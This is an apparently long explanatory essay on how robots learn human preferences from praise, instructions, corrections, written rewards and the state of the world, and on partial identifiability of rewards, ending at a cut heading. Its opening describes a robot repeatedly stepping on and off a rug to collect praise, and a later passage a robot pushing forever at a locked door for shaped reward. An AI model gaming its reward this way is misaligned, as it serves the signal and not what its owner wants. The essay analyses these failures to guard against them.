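The simplest way to use praise is to treat it as the reward itself. But if the owner praises each step off the rug, the robot can collect more praise by repeatedly stepping back on and off.

TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, avoids this problem by training a model to predict a person's feedback on each action, then choosing the action with the best predicted feedback, without adding up future praise. People also change their standards as the learner improves. COACH, a 2017 method by James MacGlashan and colleagues, therefore treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action is better or worse than what the learner's current policy usually achieves.

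In Jeon and colleagues' version, people compare the behaviour with what they expected:

P(praise) = 1 / (1 + exp(beta · [R(expected) − R(actual)])).

Suppose w is 3 and beta is 1, and the robot cuts across a corner of the rug, taking 5 steps with 1 on the rug, for a reward of −8. On the first day the owner expects it to go straight over the rug, for a reward of −10, and praises it with probability 0.88. A month later the owner expects it to go around, for a reward of −6, and praises the same path with probability 0.12. A learner that takes the ratings literally would conclude that cutting the corner has become worse. To use the formula correctly, the robot has to estimate what the owner expected, which it usually cannot observe.

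Ratings also depend on when people give them. Coroiu and colleagues had 44 participants sort crates while a robot moved around them, and give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether it had kept enough distance. Participants prompted after every third delivery gave 9.2 ratings on average, 93% of them positive, while those who chose when to rate gave 5.2, 78% of them positive. The prompts did not measurably increase mental workload, but the additional ratings were less informative, since volunteered feedback better reflected how safe people felt.

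The prompts may have encouraged approval because they appeared just after the robot finished a job. A safety stop also prevented collisions, so people could think the distance had been sufficient even if they had felt uneasy. But relying on people to volunteer ratings also has a drawback, because the team had to exclude another four people who gave none.

### Giving instructions

If G(u) is the set of trajectories that fit instruction u, then

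P(u | r) is proportional to exp(beta · average reward over G(u)).

Taken literally, "do not go into the water" allows the robot to stand still. Jeon and colleagues argue that a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have told it to do nothing. Linguists call this kind of reasoning pragmatic, and the choice rule produces it automatically because it compares the instruction with others the person could have given.

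Suppose the robot considers two possible owners equally likely. One wants it to cross on dry ground, and assigns a reward of 2 to a dry crossing and 0 to standing still. The other wants it to stay put and assigns the opposite rewards. "Do not go into the water" allows both actions, so its average reward is 1 for either owner, and the instruction considered alone is not evidence for either. But if the only alternative was "stay where you are", the first owner would choose "do not go into the water" with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27 (with beta = 1). Hearing it therefore raises the robot's probability that the owner wants a crossing from 0.50 to 0.73.

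This inference is fragile. If the robot assumes that the owner could also have said "cross on dry ground", both owners are equally likely to choose the water instruction, and the belief returns to 0.50. Pragmatic reasoning rules out the silly interpretation only if the robot has a good idea of which instructions people naturally give. The robot also has to know which trajectories fit the words, which is itself a hard problem.

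Language is especially useful for corrections because the speaker can name what should change. After a push, the robot has to guess whether the height or the tilt mattered, whereas "keep it lower" specifies the height. Bıyık describes a method that learns a reward from such comments by translating between trajectories and language. It was almost twice as fast as learning from pairwise comparisons, partly because people had to watch only one trajectory at a time. What people chose to mention was also informative. Someone who asks for larger slices of a dessert and does not mention the syrup probably cares more about the slices. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) combines demonstrations with spoken corrections and uses the words to specify which features matter.

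ReWiND, a 2025 system that Bıyık also describes, uses language to specify new tasks. Its reward model takes a video and an instruction and estimates how much of the task is complete. It trains on a few demonstrations per task. These contain hardly any failures, so the system creates some by playing part of a successful video backwards. If a six-frame video plays forward to the fourth frame and then back to the second, the correct progress scores are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6, 3/6 and 2/6. A video paired with the wrong instruction scores zero.

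The robot can then practise a new task from a description alone, with the model supplying the reward. In simulations with little data, this led to much higher success rates on unfamiliar tasks than existing methods. But a progress score mainly measures whether the robot is finishing the task, so an owner who cares how the robot does the task still has to specify that.

### Learning from several signals at once

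The update rule for pushes needs a list of features in advance. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) instead trains neural networks to compute the reward directly from the robot's state. The method turns every signal into comparisons. A demonstration should score higher than slightly bent copies of itself. A correction should score higher than the piece of motion it replaced and higher than bent copies of the correction. Rankings are already comparisons between trajectories. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley-Terry losses, and the robot then plans the path with the highest learned reward.

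In simulations with six interactions, two of each of the three kinds worked better than six of one kind or three each of two kinds. The networks performed about as well as a Bayesian learner that was given all the relevant features.

In the study with real people, 15 participants each taught a robot arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup close to a table, keeping away from a person, or scooping and pouring. Each participant used four learning methods, with six interactions per method. On the table and pouring tasks, the combined method came closer to the ideal behaviour than adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and a method designed for Atari games. On the task of keeping away from a person, it also beat behaviour cloning. Participants thought it had learned better than the other three methods, but their preference for using it again over behaviour cloning was not statistically significant.

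These results do not show how much of the advantage came from mixing signals. The adversarial and Atari methods also had to learn a policy by trial and error, and six interactions provide very little data for that. They took over 15 minutes on average, compared with about 10 for the combined method, and this difference may have affected people's opinions.

Learning without features can work less well when good features are available. In further simulations with 20 interactions, Mehta and Losey compared their method with the update rule for pushes and with a method that first learns any missing features from extra demonstrations. When all three methods had the right features, the networks did no better on any task and did worse than both alternatives at keeping a cup upright. The networks did better than both alternatives on two of three tasks when one feature was missing, and on all three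 when there were no features. They can still learn from accidents. If a push lowers a mug but also tilts it, the loss rewards the whole corrected motion, including the tilt.

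## Evidence from written rewards and from the state of the world

Some evidence about what people want exists before a robot first acts. Someone may have written a reward function for it, and people have usually been living or working in the place where it will operate.

### A written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward has certain situations in mind and checks that the reward leads to good behaviour in them. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in those situations, rather than as a final order. Let v be the written weights, w the true weights, and phi(v) the average feature totals of a robot that follows v in the training environment. Then

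P(v | w) = exp(beta · w · phi(v)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(beta · w · phi(v')) over every reward v' the designer could have written. This is the usual choice rule, with reward functions as the options.

Suppose the owner writes a penalty of 2 per rug step while thinking only of the room with routes A and B. Any penalty above 1 would have sent the robot around the rug in this room, so the number is no more informative than a walk around the rug. If the owner was choosing between two rewards, one leading to each route, the robot's beliefs change exactly as they did after the walk. A robot that took the number literally would instead use 2 in every room.

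Z(w) differs between candidate values of w, so it does not cancel in Bayes' rule. It is hard to compute because the designer could have written infinitely many rewards, and each term requires the robot to solve a planning problem to find phi(v'). One approximation sums over a random sample of rewards. Another borrows the normalising term from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the designer as having given beta demonstrations of the behaviour the written reward produces.

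### Lava and cautious planning

In the team's main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward does not penalise it. The training map contains no lava, so phi(v) includes zero lava cells whatever reward she writes. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the likelihood, so the robot's belief about that weight stays at the prior.

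Suppose the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, and each step gives a reward of −1. A straight route takes 4 steps, one of them on lava, so its total reward is −14, −4 or +6. A detour around the lava takes 6 steps, for a total of −6. The straight route averages −4, so a robot that maximises expected reward walks into the lava. A cautious robot compares the worst cases, −14 and −6, and takes the detour.

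If the robot's beliefs are right, planning with the average reward minimises the expected loss, so the worst-case rule can do worse on average. The worst-case rule makes sense when the prior is little more than a guess and some mistakes are irreversible. A better prior can make it unnecessary. If the robot gave −10 a probability of 0.5 and the other two weights 0.25 each, the straight route would be worth −6.5 on average, and a robot planning with the average reward would also avoid the lava. The worst-case rule also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, which is the team's own example.

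The worst case also depends on where each reward function sets its zero. Suppose option 1 is worth 5 under one candidate reward and 1 under another, while option 2 is worth 4 and 2. The cautious choice is option 2, because its lowest value is higher. Adding 10 to every value under the second candidate changes no preference, but option 1 is now worth 5 and 11 and option 2 is worth 4 and 12, so the cautious choice switches to option 1. The robot therefore needs a common reference point. Setting the average behaviour from training to zero worked best in the team's tests, perhaps because the test maps resembled the training maps.

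The main experiment measured how often a simulated robot entered lava on test maps that were 5% lava. In one version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain. In another, it had two sensors whose readings agreed during training, but on lava one gave the reading for grass and the other gave the reading for the target. In a third, it had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of each cell. Inverse reward design with cautious planning avoided lava much better than following the written reward literally. All methods did worse in a fourth version, where the reward depended on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava and could misclassify it as the target.

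The team generated the written rewards itself, some at random, without any human designers, so the experiment does not test whether the model describes the mistakes people make. The robot also needs correct information about which situations the designer had in mind. If it wrongly assumes that she tested the reward on lava, it will infer from the missing penalty that lava is harmless.

Later methods get more information from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets her write a separate reward for each training environment and combines them as independent evidence, so she does not need to find one reward that works in every environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer answer questions as well. Other kinds of feedback can also help. In a case study by Jeon and colleagues, a robot arm had to balance efficiency against its distance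 from a person and from a table. Equal weights gave good motions in two training scenes, but so did many other weights, some of which gave bad motions in two new scenes. One improved trajectory and one comparison ruled out all the weights that failed in any of the four scenes.

### What an intact vase shows

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a fragile vase stands in the middle of a busy room and is still intact, people have probably been walking around it. The robot does not see them do so, so it considers every past that could have led to the present state s:

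P(s | r) = sum of P(trajectory | r) over all trajectories that end in s.

Suppose the short way across a room takes 4 steps and breaks a vase, and the way around takes 6. The robot considers penalties of 0 and 5 for a broken vase equally likely. With beta = 1, an owner who crosses once leaves the vase intact with probability 0.12 if the penalty is 0, and 0.95 if it is 5. Seeing the intact vase therefore raises the robot's probability that the penalty is 5 from 0.50 to 0.89. If the owner has crossed three times and the vase is still intact, that probability rises above 0.99.

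If the owner may never have gone near the vase, the sum also includes pasts in which they stayed away. Giving those pasts half the probability changes the two likelihoods to 0.56 and 0.98, and the belief rises only to 0.64. A rug that shows no footprints provides no such evidence, because the room looks the same whichever way people walked.

The method, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), adds the inferred reward to an incomplete written one. Shah and colleagues compared it with following the written reward alone and with two penalties for side effects, one for any change in the features and one for making states harder to reach.

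| Environment | Written reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost states | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near the robot's path | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Apples to pick, with no written goal | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward mentions this | Works | Only if small | Only if small | Works |
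| Train needs a battery, and the reward omits this | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Vase far from the owner's path | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |

The penalty for change led the robot to step on the toy train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. Neither penalty gave the robot a way to learn that using up a battery was welcome. RLSP inferred this because one battery was already gone and the train was running. In the apple example, it inferred from two apples in a basket that the owner wanted more.

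The robot using RLSP broke the faraway vase because the algorithm was given the owner's starting point, and no sensible route from there passed the vase. When RLSP instead treated every starting point as equally likely, some possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

The method must also assume how long the owner has been acting. If the robot assumes too short a time, it learns little, since one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid but gets worse at inferring tasks. For example, two apples picked in 100 steps suggest that the owner hardly cares about apples.

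Finally, the robot has to know how the world works so that it can separate what people did from what would have happened anyway. A robot that doesn't know that dust settles by itself may conclude that the owner wants dusty shelves. The method also can't detect that people like something if they did not bring it about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere.

### Beyond small grids

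Adding up every possible past is feasible only in small environments. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead uses neural networks trained to simulate backwards from the observed state. The algorithm, Deep RLSP, then simulates forwards from the resulting starting points, using a policy trained on the current reward. It raises the weights of features that are more common in the backward runs than in the forward runs, and lowers the weights of those that are less common. If the current reward favours breaking the vase, the forward runs break it while the backward runs end with it intact, so the update shifts the reward towards keeping it intact.

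A neural network can't learn the reward directly from one state, because it could reward that exact state and nothing else. Deep RLSP therefore learns general features from other data first and infers only their weights from the observed state.

The team tested this on simulated robots, using states sampled from policies that had already mastered a task. For a two-legged "cheetah" running backwards, a policy trained on the true reward scored 13,361. From a single state, Deep RLSP scored 5,730, while a much simpler method that only rewarded similarity to the observed state scored 12,443. The state included the speed of each joint, which nearly reveals the task. At balancing a pendulum, the simpler method scored 6 out of 1,000, but Deep RLSP scored only 303. Deep RLSP's most impressive result was learning from a single state to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though the robot sometimes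 fell over and the team judged its success from videos.

AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) contrasts this single state with the 750 human comparisons needed to teach the cheetah to run. That overstates the saving, because an agent had already done the work of learning to balance. But in a home, people do the equivalent work for their own benefit. Deep RLSP faces more serious obstacles. It needs a simulator, and Lindner and colleagues found the backward models hard to train well.

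Recent research on household robots often looks for patterns in how people arrange things, without simulating the past. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 online workers each arrange six sets of objects in a virtual pantry, fridge or similar space. Their method uses a language model to summarise where a user has put each kind of object, allowing for several acceptable places, and then to put away new objects. It reproduced users' arrangements better than the earlier methods they tested. In a comparison using one fridge, real people were less consistent from one arrangement to the next than the simulated users of earlier work, who followed fixed rules. However, the workers placed every object on purpose, which people don't always do in a lived-in kitchen.

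### Why the owner pressed stop instead of pushing

When a person can either push a robot or stop it, the choice between the two is also evidence, which Jeon and colleagues model with its own beta. In their formula, the probability of choosing kind i of feedback is

P(kind i | r) = exp(beta0 · R_i) / [sum over every kind j of exp(beta0 · R_j)],

where R_i is the average reward of the behaviour that results from kind i, and beta0 measures how carefully the person chooses between kinds.

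Suppose stopping is worth 0, and the only possible push would send the robot through lava to a goal worth 5. If crossing the lava is worth −2, the push is worth 3, and with beta0 = 1 the owner would stop the robot only 5% of the time. If crossing the lava is worth −10, the push is worth −5, and the owner would stop the robot 99% of the time. If both values were equally likely beforehand, seeing the owner stop the robot raises the probability of −10 to 0.95.

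The experiment used a small grid with a goal and lava, and a simulated person who could either correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so switching off was best, and a robot that took the person's choice between the two into account became more certain that lava was bad. In the other layout, a correction was best, and the robot could infer that reaching the goal mattered because the person had not switched it off. This robot's advantage over one that considered only the feedback itself grew with beta0.

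A wrong value of beta0 hardly changed the robot's beliefs as long as the person chose with some care. The harm came from assuming care when the person chose at random. This is a realistic danger because people may press stop only because the button is closer, or because they don't know that the robot can learn from a push. Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption of care for people who choose poorly. Dropping it is also safer until the robot has seen a person use more than one kind of feedback.

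### Accidents, habits and other people

The obvious objection to learning from traces is that nobody intended much of what a robot finds in a home. Lindner and colleagues mention a room that is messy because its owner is too busy to clean it. A low beta allows for random lapses, but a mess that builds up every week looks more like a preference the longer it lasts.

Habit is harder to separate from preference. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) distinguish four reasons people put an object where they do: it fits the space, it is easy to reach, it belongs with related objects, or people would expect to find it there. A mug next to the kettle could be there for any of these reasons. If someone moves the kettle to a high shelf, the mug should move too if it was there because it belongs with the kettle, but stay if the owner wants it within reach.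 One arrangement can't show which reason applies, although several over time might.

A room also reflects the wishes of everyone who uses it. RLSP and Deep RLSP assume a single person, while *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that a household's unwritten rules may develop through conflict. The position of a lamp may therefore show only which flatmate got their way. *EgoAsk* (2026) lists ownership and emotional value among the things a household robot has to learn, and a photograph of the room seldom shows either.

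These problems matter less when the robot is deciding what to leave alone. If a detour lowers the reward by 2 and breaking a valued vase lowers it by 20, the robot should go around whenever the chance that someone values the vase is above 10%. Weak evidence is therefore enough, and it makes little difference whether the owner or a flatmate values the vase. An intact vase is the strongest evidence when it would probably have broken if nobody had taken care.

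Starting a new task on the basis of a trace requires much better evidence. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is desirable, because the robot might do the inferred task instead of the one it was given. Picking the owner's apples or rearranging a desk can be hard to undo, while asking first usually takes a few seconds. The same applies to a written reward outside the situations it was written for. If a familiar route is only slightly worse, the robot should take it, and if the unfamiliar option might be very valuable, it should ask. A clear instruction about the case at hand should override either kind of trace, since an owner who says that the old vase can go knows more about it than the robot can infer from finding it intact.

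## What even unlimited data cannot settle

More data does not always narrow down the reward. An owner who never makes a mistake takes route B, around the rug, whether w is 2 or 50, so a learner that watches a million such walks learns no more about w than it did from the first. This problem, in which different rewards produce exactly the same data, is called partial identifiability.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) group together rewards that would produce the same data from a given source. Unlimited data can identify the right group, but the choice within it depends on the learner's prior or on arbitrary details of the algorithm. A use of the learned reward is safe if it gives the same result for every reward in the group. In the original room, planning a route is safe because every w above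 1 sends the robot around the rug. If the way around grows to 10 steps, planning is no longer safe, because the robot should cross the rug if w is 2 and go around if w is 50.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

One way to change a reward without changing the best policy is potential shaping. Choose any number Phi(s) for each state s, with zero for states where the task ends. The new reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s' is

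R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + gamma · Phi(s') − Phi(s).

Suppose a robot starts in the hall and has to reach the garden. Going straight there earns 5. Going through the kitchen earns nothing at first, but the robot picks up a drink there and earns 10 for bringing it to the garden. Let gamma be 0.9, and let Phi be 2 for the hall, 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the garden.

| Step | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
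|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to garden | 5 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| Kitchen to garden | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

Under the original reward, the direct route returns 5 and the kitchen route returns 0.9 · 10 = 9. Under the shaped reward, they return 3 and 7. Both returns fall by 2, the hall's potential, because the robot loses on leaving the kitchen whatever it gained on entering. The kitchen route stays 4 ahead, so even a Boltzmann-rational teacher would behave identically under both rewards. Yet the shaped reward is positive for entering the kitchen and zero for delivering the drink.

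Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much of the reward a noisy teacher's policy leaves undetermined when the reward depends on the state and action. With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The policy has 5 probabilities in each state, but they must sum to 1, so it provides only 80 independent numbers. That leaves 20 numbers undetermined, one per state.

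Skalse and colleagues describe another kind of ambiguity, which arises when the reward also depends on the outcome of an action. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal chance. The action earns 5 on average whether the rewards for the two states are 0 and 10 or 10 and 0. The teacher has to choose before knowing the outcome, so only the average affects the choice. Any redistribution of the reward over the outcomes that keeps this average leaves the teacher's behaviour unchanged.

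### What each source determines

The table below gives results from Skalse and colleagues for a fixed environment. They assume unlimited data, a teacher who follows the stated rule exactly, and a learner who knows that rule, including beta.

| Source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Everything except which actions are best in each state |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution over outcomes |
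| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping, if all starting states have the same potential, and rewards for steps the robot can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Perfect comparisons of clips | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments everything except the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are zero |

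The first row assumes that when several actions tie for best, the teacher takes each of them some of the time. Without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would again fit any behaviour.

One source of data is less ambiguous than another if it distinguishes every pair of reward functions that the other does, and more. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories are less ambiguous in this sense than Boltzmann-rational demonstrations. If the Boltzmann rule held exactly and data were unlimited, adding these demonstrations to the comparisons would give the learner no new information about the reward. In practice, the demonstrations are useful for how much they reveal when data is scarce. Combining some other pairs of sources does reduce the ambiguity, because each source distinguishes reward functions that the other cannot.

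The surprising result is that noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. Suppose w is 2 and the owner compares routes A and B many times. An owner who never errs always prefers B, which shows only that w is above 1. With beta = 1, a Boltzmann-rational owner prefers B 88% of the time. The learner can turn this percentage back into a difference in reward:

R(B) − R(A) = (1/beta) · log(P / (1 − P)) = log(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2.

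Under the Boltzmann rule, mistakes become rarer as the difference grows, so we can infer the difference from their frequency. Here 2w − 2 = 2, so w must be 2.

This extra information depends on the noise rule. If beta is actually 2, the same 88% means that w is 1.5. If the owner presses the wrong button 12% of the time no matter how different the routes are, the percentage is the same for w = 1.1 and w = 50, so the noise gives no information about the size of w. The extra information also depends on the owner judging the pair afresh each time rather than repeating a remembered answer. I would therefore treat the advantage of noisy comparisons as a fact about the Boltzmann model, not as a reason to want careless teachers.

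The result for clips also relies on unusual questions, because the proof finds the reward for a single step by comparing that step with a clip that contains no steps. If the learner only shows clips of equal length, adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change any of the teacher's answers, but it can greatly change which behavior is best. For example, if a robot gets a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches a door, adding 2 makes each step's reward +1, which gives the robot a reason never to reach the door.

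The table also assumes that people judge clips by summed reward. If they judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues argue, comparisons can't reveal potential-based shaping. In the example, going straight to the garden has a regret of 9 − 5 = 4 under the original reward and 7 − 3 = 4 under the shaped one.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

The ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data mostly doesn't matter if we only want the best policy in a fixed environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for demonstrations from optimal and Boltzmann-rational teachers and for noisy comparisons, all the rewards that fit the data have the same best policies.

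Even perfect comparisons of outcomes may not show a robot how to act when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a task can end well, passably or badly, and the rewards for these endings could be either 10, 4 and 0 or 10, 6 and 0. Both sets rank the endings in the same order, so comparing the endings cannot reveal which set is right. But suppose the robot must choose between a certain passable ending and an even chance of a good or bad one, which is worth 5 on average. It should take the gamble under the first set and choose the passable ending under the second. Asking the robot's owner to compare such gambles would help, provided the owner weighs probabilities correctly.

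Another exception concerns how people discount the future. They often seem to discount hyperbolically rather than by a constant factor gamma, so a reward t steps away might count 1/(1 + t) as much. In an example from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025), joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits afterwards have a reward of 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that demonstrations from people who discount this way do not, in general, contain enough information to identify the right policy, even if the learner knows how the person discounts.

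The reassurance also assumes that the robot finds the best policy. In practice, learning algorithms often find a worse one, so the ranking of the other policies matters too. Suppose the robot fails to find route B and has to choose between route A and a 12-step route with 1 step on the rug. It should take A if w is 2 and the longer route if w is 50, but it can't tell which is right from watching an owner who always takes B.

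### Learning in one place and acting in another

The reassurance fails more seriously when the robot learns in one environment and acts in another. Take the action with two equally likely outcomes, and suppose that at deployment the first outcome becomes 90% likely. The rewards (0, 10) now make the action worth 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 10 = 1, and (10, 0) make it worth 9. If the alternative is a safe action worth 4, the robot should avoid the risky action under the first pair of rewards and take it under the second, even though both pairs made it worth 5 during training and so favoured taking it.

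Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever values we choose for the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward fits the training data perfectly and gives those actions exactly those values at deployment. If the two rewards in our example are x and y, the training data require 0.5x + 0.5y = 5. For the action to be worth 100 at deployment, we also need 0.9x + 0.1y = 100. Because the probabilities changed, both equations can hold at once, with x = 123.75 and y = −113.75. The same argument works for any other target value.

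This applies to every source that the learner could in principle compute from Q-values, including all the standard kinds of demonstration. It is a serious problem for robots that learn in simulation, where the physics always differs a little from reality.

But the theorem allows rewards of any size, which makes small changes in the odds look worse than they are. If the probability of the first outcome rises only to 51%, x must be 4,755 for the action to be worth 100. If we know that both rewards lie between 0 and 10, the action must be worth between 4.9 and 5.1. At 90%, the range is 1 to 9. So limits on the reward protect a robot against small changes in the odds, but not large ones. They also do little for outcomes that never occurred in training, since the data don't constrain the rewards for those outcomes.

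Comparisons of clips avoid the problem of redistribution, because the person sees which outcome occurred in each clip and can say which outcome is better. This is an advantage over demonstrations when the odds may change, but it still requires clips of every outcome that matters.

### Teaching in several environments

The most direct way to reduce ambiguity about the reward is to observe the teacher in more than one environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes ambiguity that is only a matter of how we write the reward down from ambiguity that more environments can remove.

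*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how quickly this can work when the learner designs the tasks. Suppose each state has an unknown reward between −1 and 1, and in each state the teacher can stay or move to a reference state worth 0. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and watches what the teacher does. If the teacher stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the state's reward is at least 0.5. Each round halves the range for every state at once, so ten rounds narrow it from 2 to about 0.002. The teacher makes no mistakes, so the precision comes from the known bonuses and penalties, not from noise.

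Few real learners can rearrange tasks so freely. When the tasks arrive in an arbitrary order, Amin and colleagues cannot guarantee that the learner ever identifies the reward. If every task is the same, for instance, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never needs to resolve the ambiguity. They instead guarantee a limit on how often the learner makes a serious mistake, provided the person demonstrates the right behaviour after each one.

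For Boltzmann-like teachers and rewards that depend on the state and action, Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough if they differ in the right way, or even one environment with two different discounts. In the drink example with gamma = 0.4, the kitchen route returns only 4 under the original reward, so the teacher goes straight to the garden. Under the shaped reward, the kitchen route still returns 7, compared with 3 for the direct route, so the teacher goes through the kitchen. Watching a teacher with each discount is therefore enough to tell the two rewards apart.

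To learn how an action's expected reward is divided among its possible outcomes, the learner needs to see the teacher's choices under different odds. Suppose those choices show that an action is worth 5 when its two outcomes are equally likely, and 1 when the first is 90% likely. Only a reward of 0 for the first outcome and 10 for the second fits both values. With three possible outcomes, the learner would need three suitably different sets of odds.

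Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn Cao and colleagues' condition into one that a computer can easily check from the transition probabilities, before anyone collects a demonstration. They also found that if part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does, no number of teachers is enough to identify the full reward. For example, an owner who loves sunshine can't make the sun come out, so their behaviour may never fully show that preference. The gap is harmless if a robot only tidies the house, but it matters if the robot books the owner's holidays.

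Full identification of the reward is often unnecessary. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits two teachers leads to the best policy in a third environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the reward transfers better the more the two teachers' environments differ, by a geometric measure of what each one reveals. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) finds that even with unlimited data, an error can remain wherever a new environment depends on something that none of the training environments reveal.

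### Simpler rewards and safer guesses

If nobody can teach in a second environment, the learner can make the simplifying assumption that the reward depends only on the state and action. This rules out redistribution, because the only possible reward for the risky action is then 5. But if the owner cares about the outcome, the robot will wrongly use 5 at deployment when the true average is 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) criticises earlier analyses for leaving out the outcome, since this hides part of the problem.

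Ignoring the outcome can also make potential shaping dangerous. Suppose the robot has learned the shaped reward from the drink example as a reward for heading to the kitchen, whether or not it gets there. If someone locks the kitchen door, the robot still earns 7 for each attempt. With gamma = 0.9, trying forever returns 70, compared with 3 for going to the garden, so it keeps pushing at the locked door. If the shaped reward depended on the outcome, a failed attempt would earn 0.9 · 2 − 2 = −0.2, and the robot would go to the garden.

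Another way to get a single answer is to adopt a convention, such as a reward of zero for one reference action in every state. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the transferred reward is defined only once a convention is chosen. Their method jointly estimates the reward and its consequences in the new environment, so the result is less sensitive to errors in the estimated reward. But the method can't correct a wrong convention, and the demonstrations don't show which convention is right.

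In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) accept the ambiguity and ask how large an error it can cause. They object that Skalse and colleagues' test only checks whether some reward in the group gives a different result, even though the difference may be tiny. Their approach keeps every reward that fits the data, called the feasible region, and chooses the answer whose largest possible error is smallest. If the risky action could be worth anything from 1 to 9 at deployment, the answer is 5, which can be wrong by at most 4. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward from the region could answer 9 when the truth was 1, an error of 8.

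They illustrate this with a simulated person, Alice, who prefers one way of driving down a small road to another by 0.39 units of reward. Six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, were consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The method estimated 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, while an arbitrary choice from that range could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. But the range includes negative values, so the feedback did not establish which way of driving Alice preferred. The error bound is arguably the most useful output, because it shows the designer when to collect more feedback before relying on the estimate.

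Guarding against the worst case can be too cautious, as in the lava example. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) instead uses an average of the rewards in the feasible region. This keeps the error small on average without further assumptions to shrink the region, but the error in a new environment may still be large for any particular owner.

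## How much each kind of data tells the learner

A real teacher gives perhaps five demonstrations or a few hundred comparisons, so it matters how much the learner gets from each one. There are two common measures. One is how far the data shrinks the feasible region, the set of rewards that still fit. The other is information gain, measured in bits, where one bit halves the possibilities. For a teacher's choice c and a reward r,

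information gain = average of log2 [P(c | r) / P(c)],

where P(c) is how likely the robot thought the choice was before seeing it. The average covers every reward the robot considers possible and every choice the teacher might then make.

Suppose a room has four routes, and the robot considers w = 1, 3, 5 and 7 equally likely.

| Steps | Steps on the rug | Best route if w is |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | below 2 |
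| 6 | 2 | between 2 and 4 |
| 10 | 1 | between 4 and 6 |
| 16 | 0 | above 6 |

If an owner who never errs demonstrates the 10-step route, that route must be at least as good as each of the other three. This gives three inequalities, w ≥ 3, w ≥ 4 and w ≤ 6, and w = 5 is the only candidate that satisfies them all. Narrowing four candidates to one gains 2 bits. A comparison gives only one inequality. The most informative comparison here, between the 4-step and 16-step routes, splits the candidates at w = 4 and gains 1 bit.

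A two-way comparison can give the robot at most 1 bit of information about the reward on average. The gain equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the reward, and the uncertainty about a question with two possible answers is at most 1 bit. A surprising answer can give more than 1 bit, but then the expected answer gives less. A demonstration can average more than 1 bit because the teacher picks from many options. In the original room, which has only routes A and B, a demonstration gives no more information than a comparison.

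### Few queries and many

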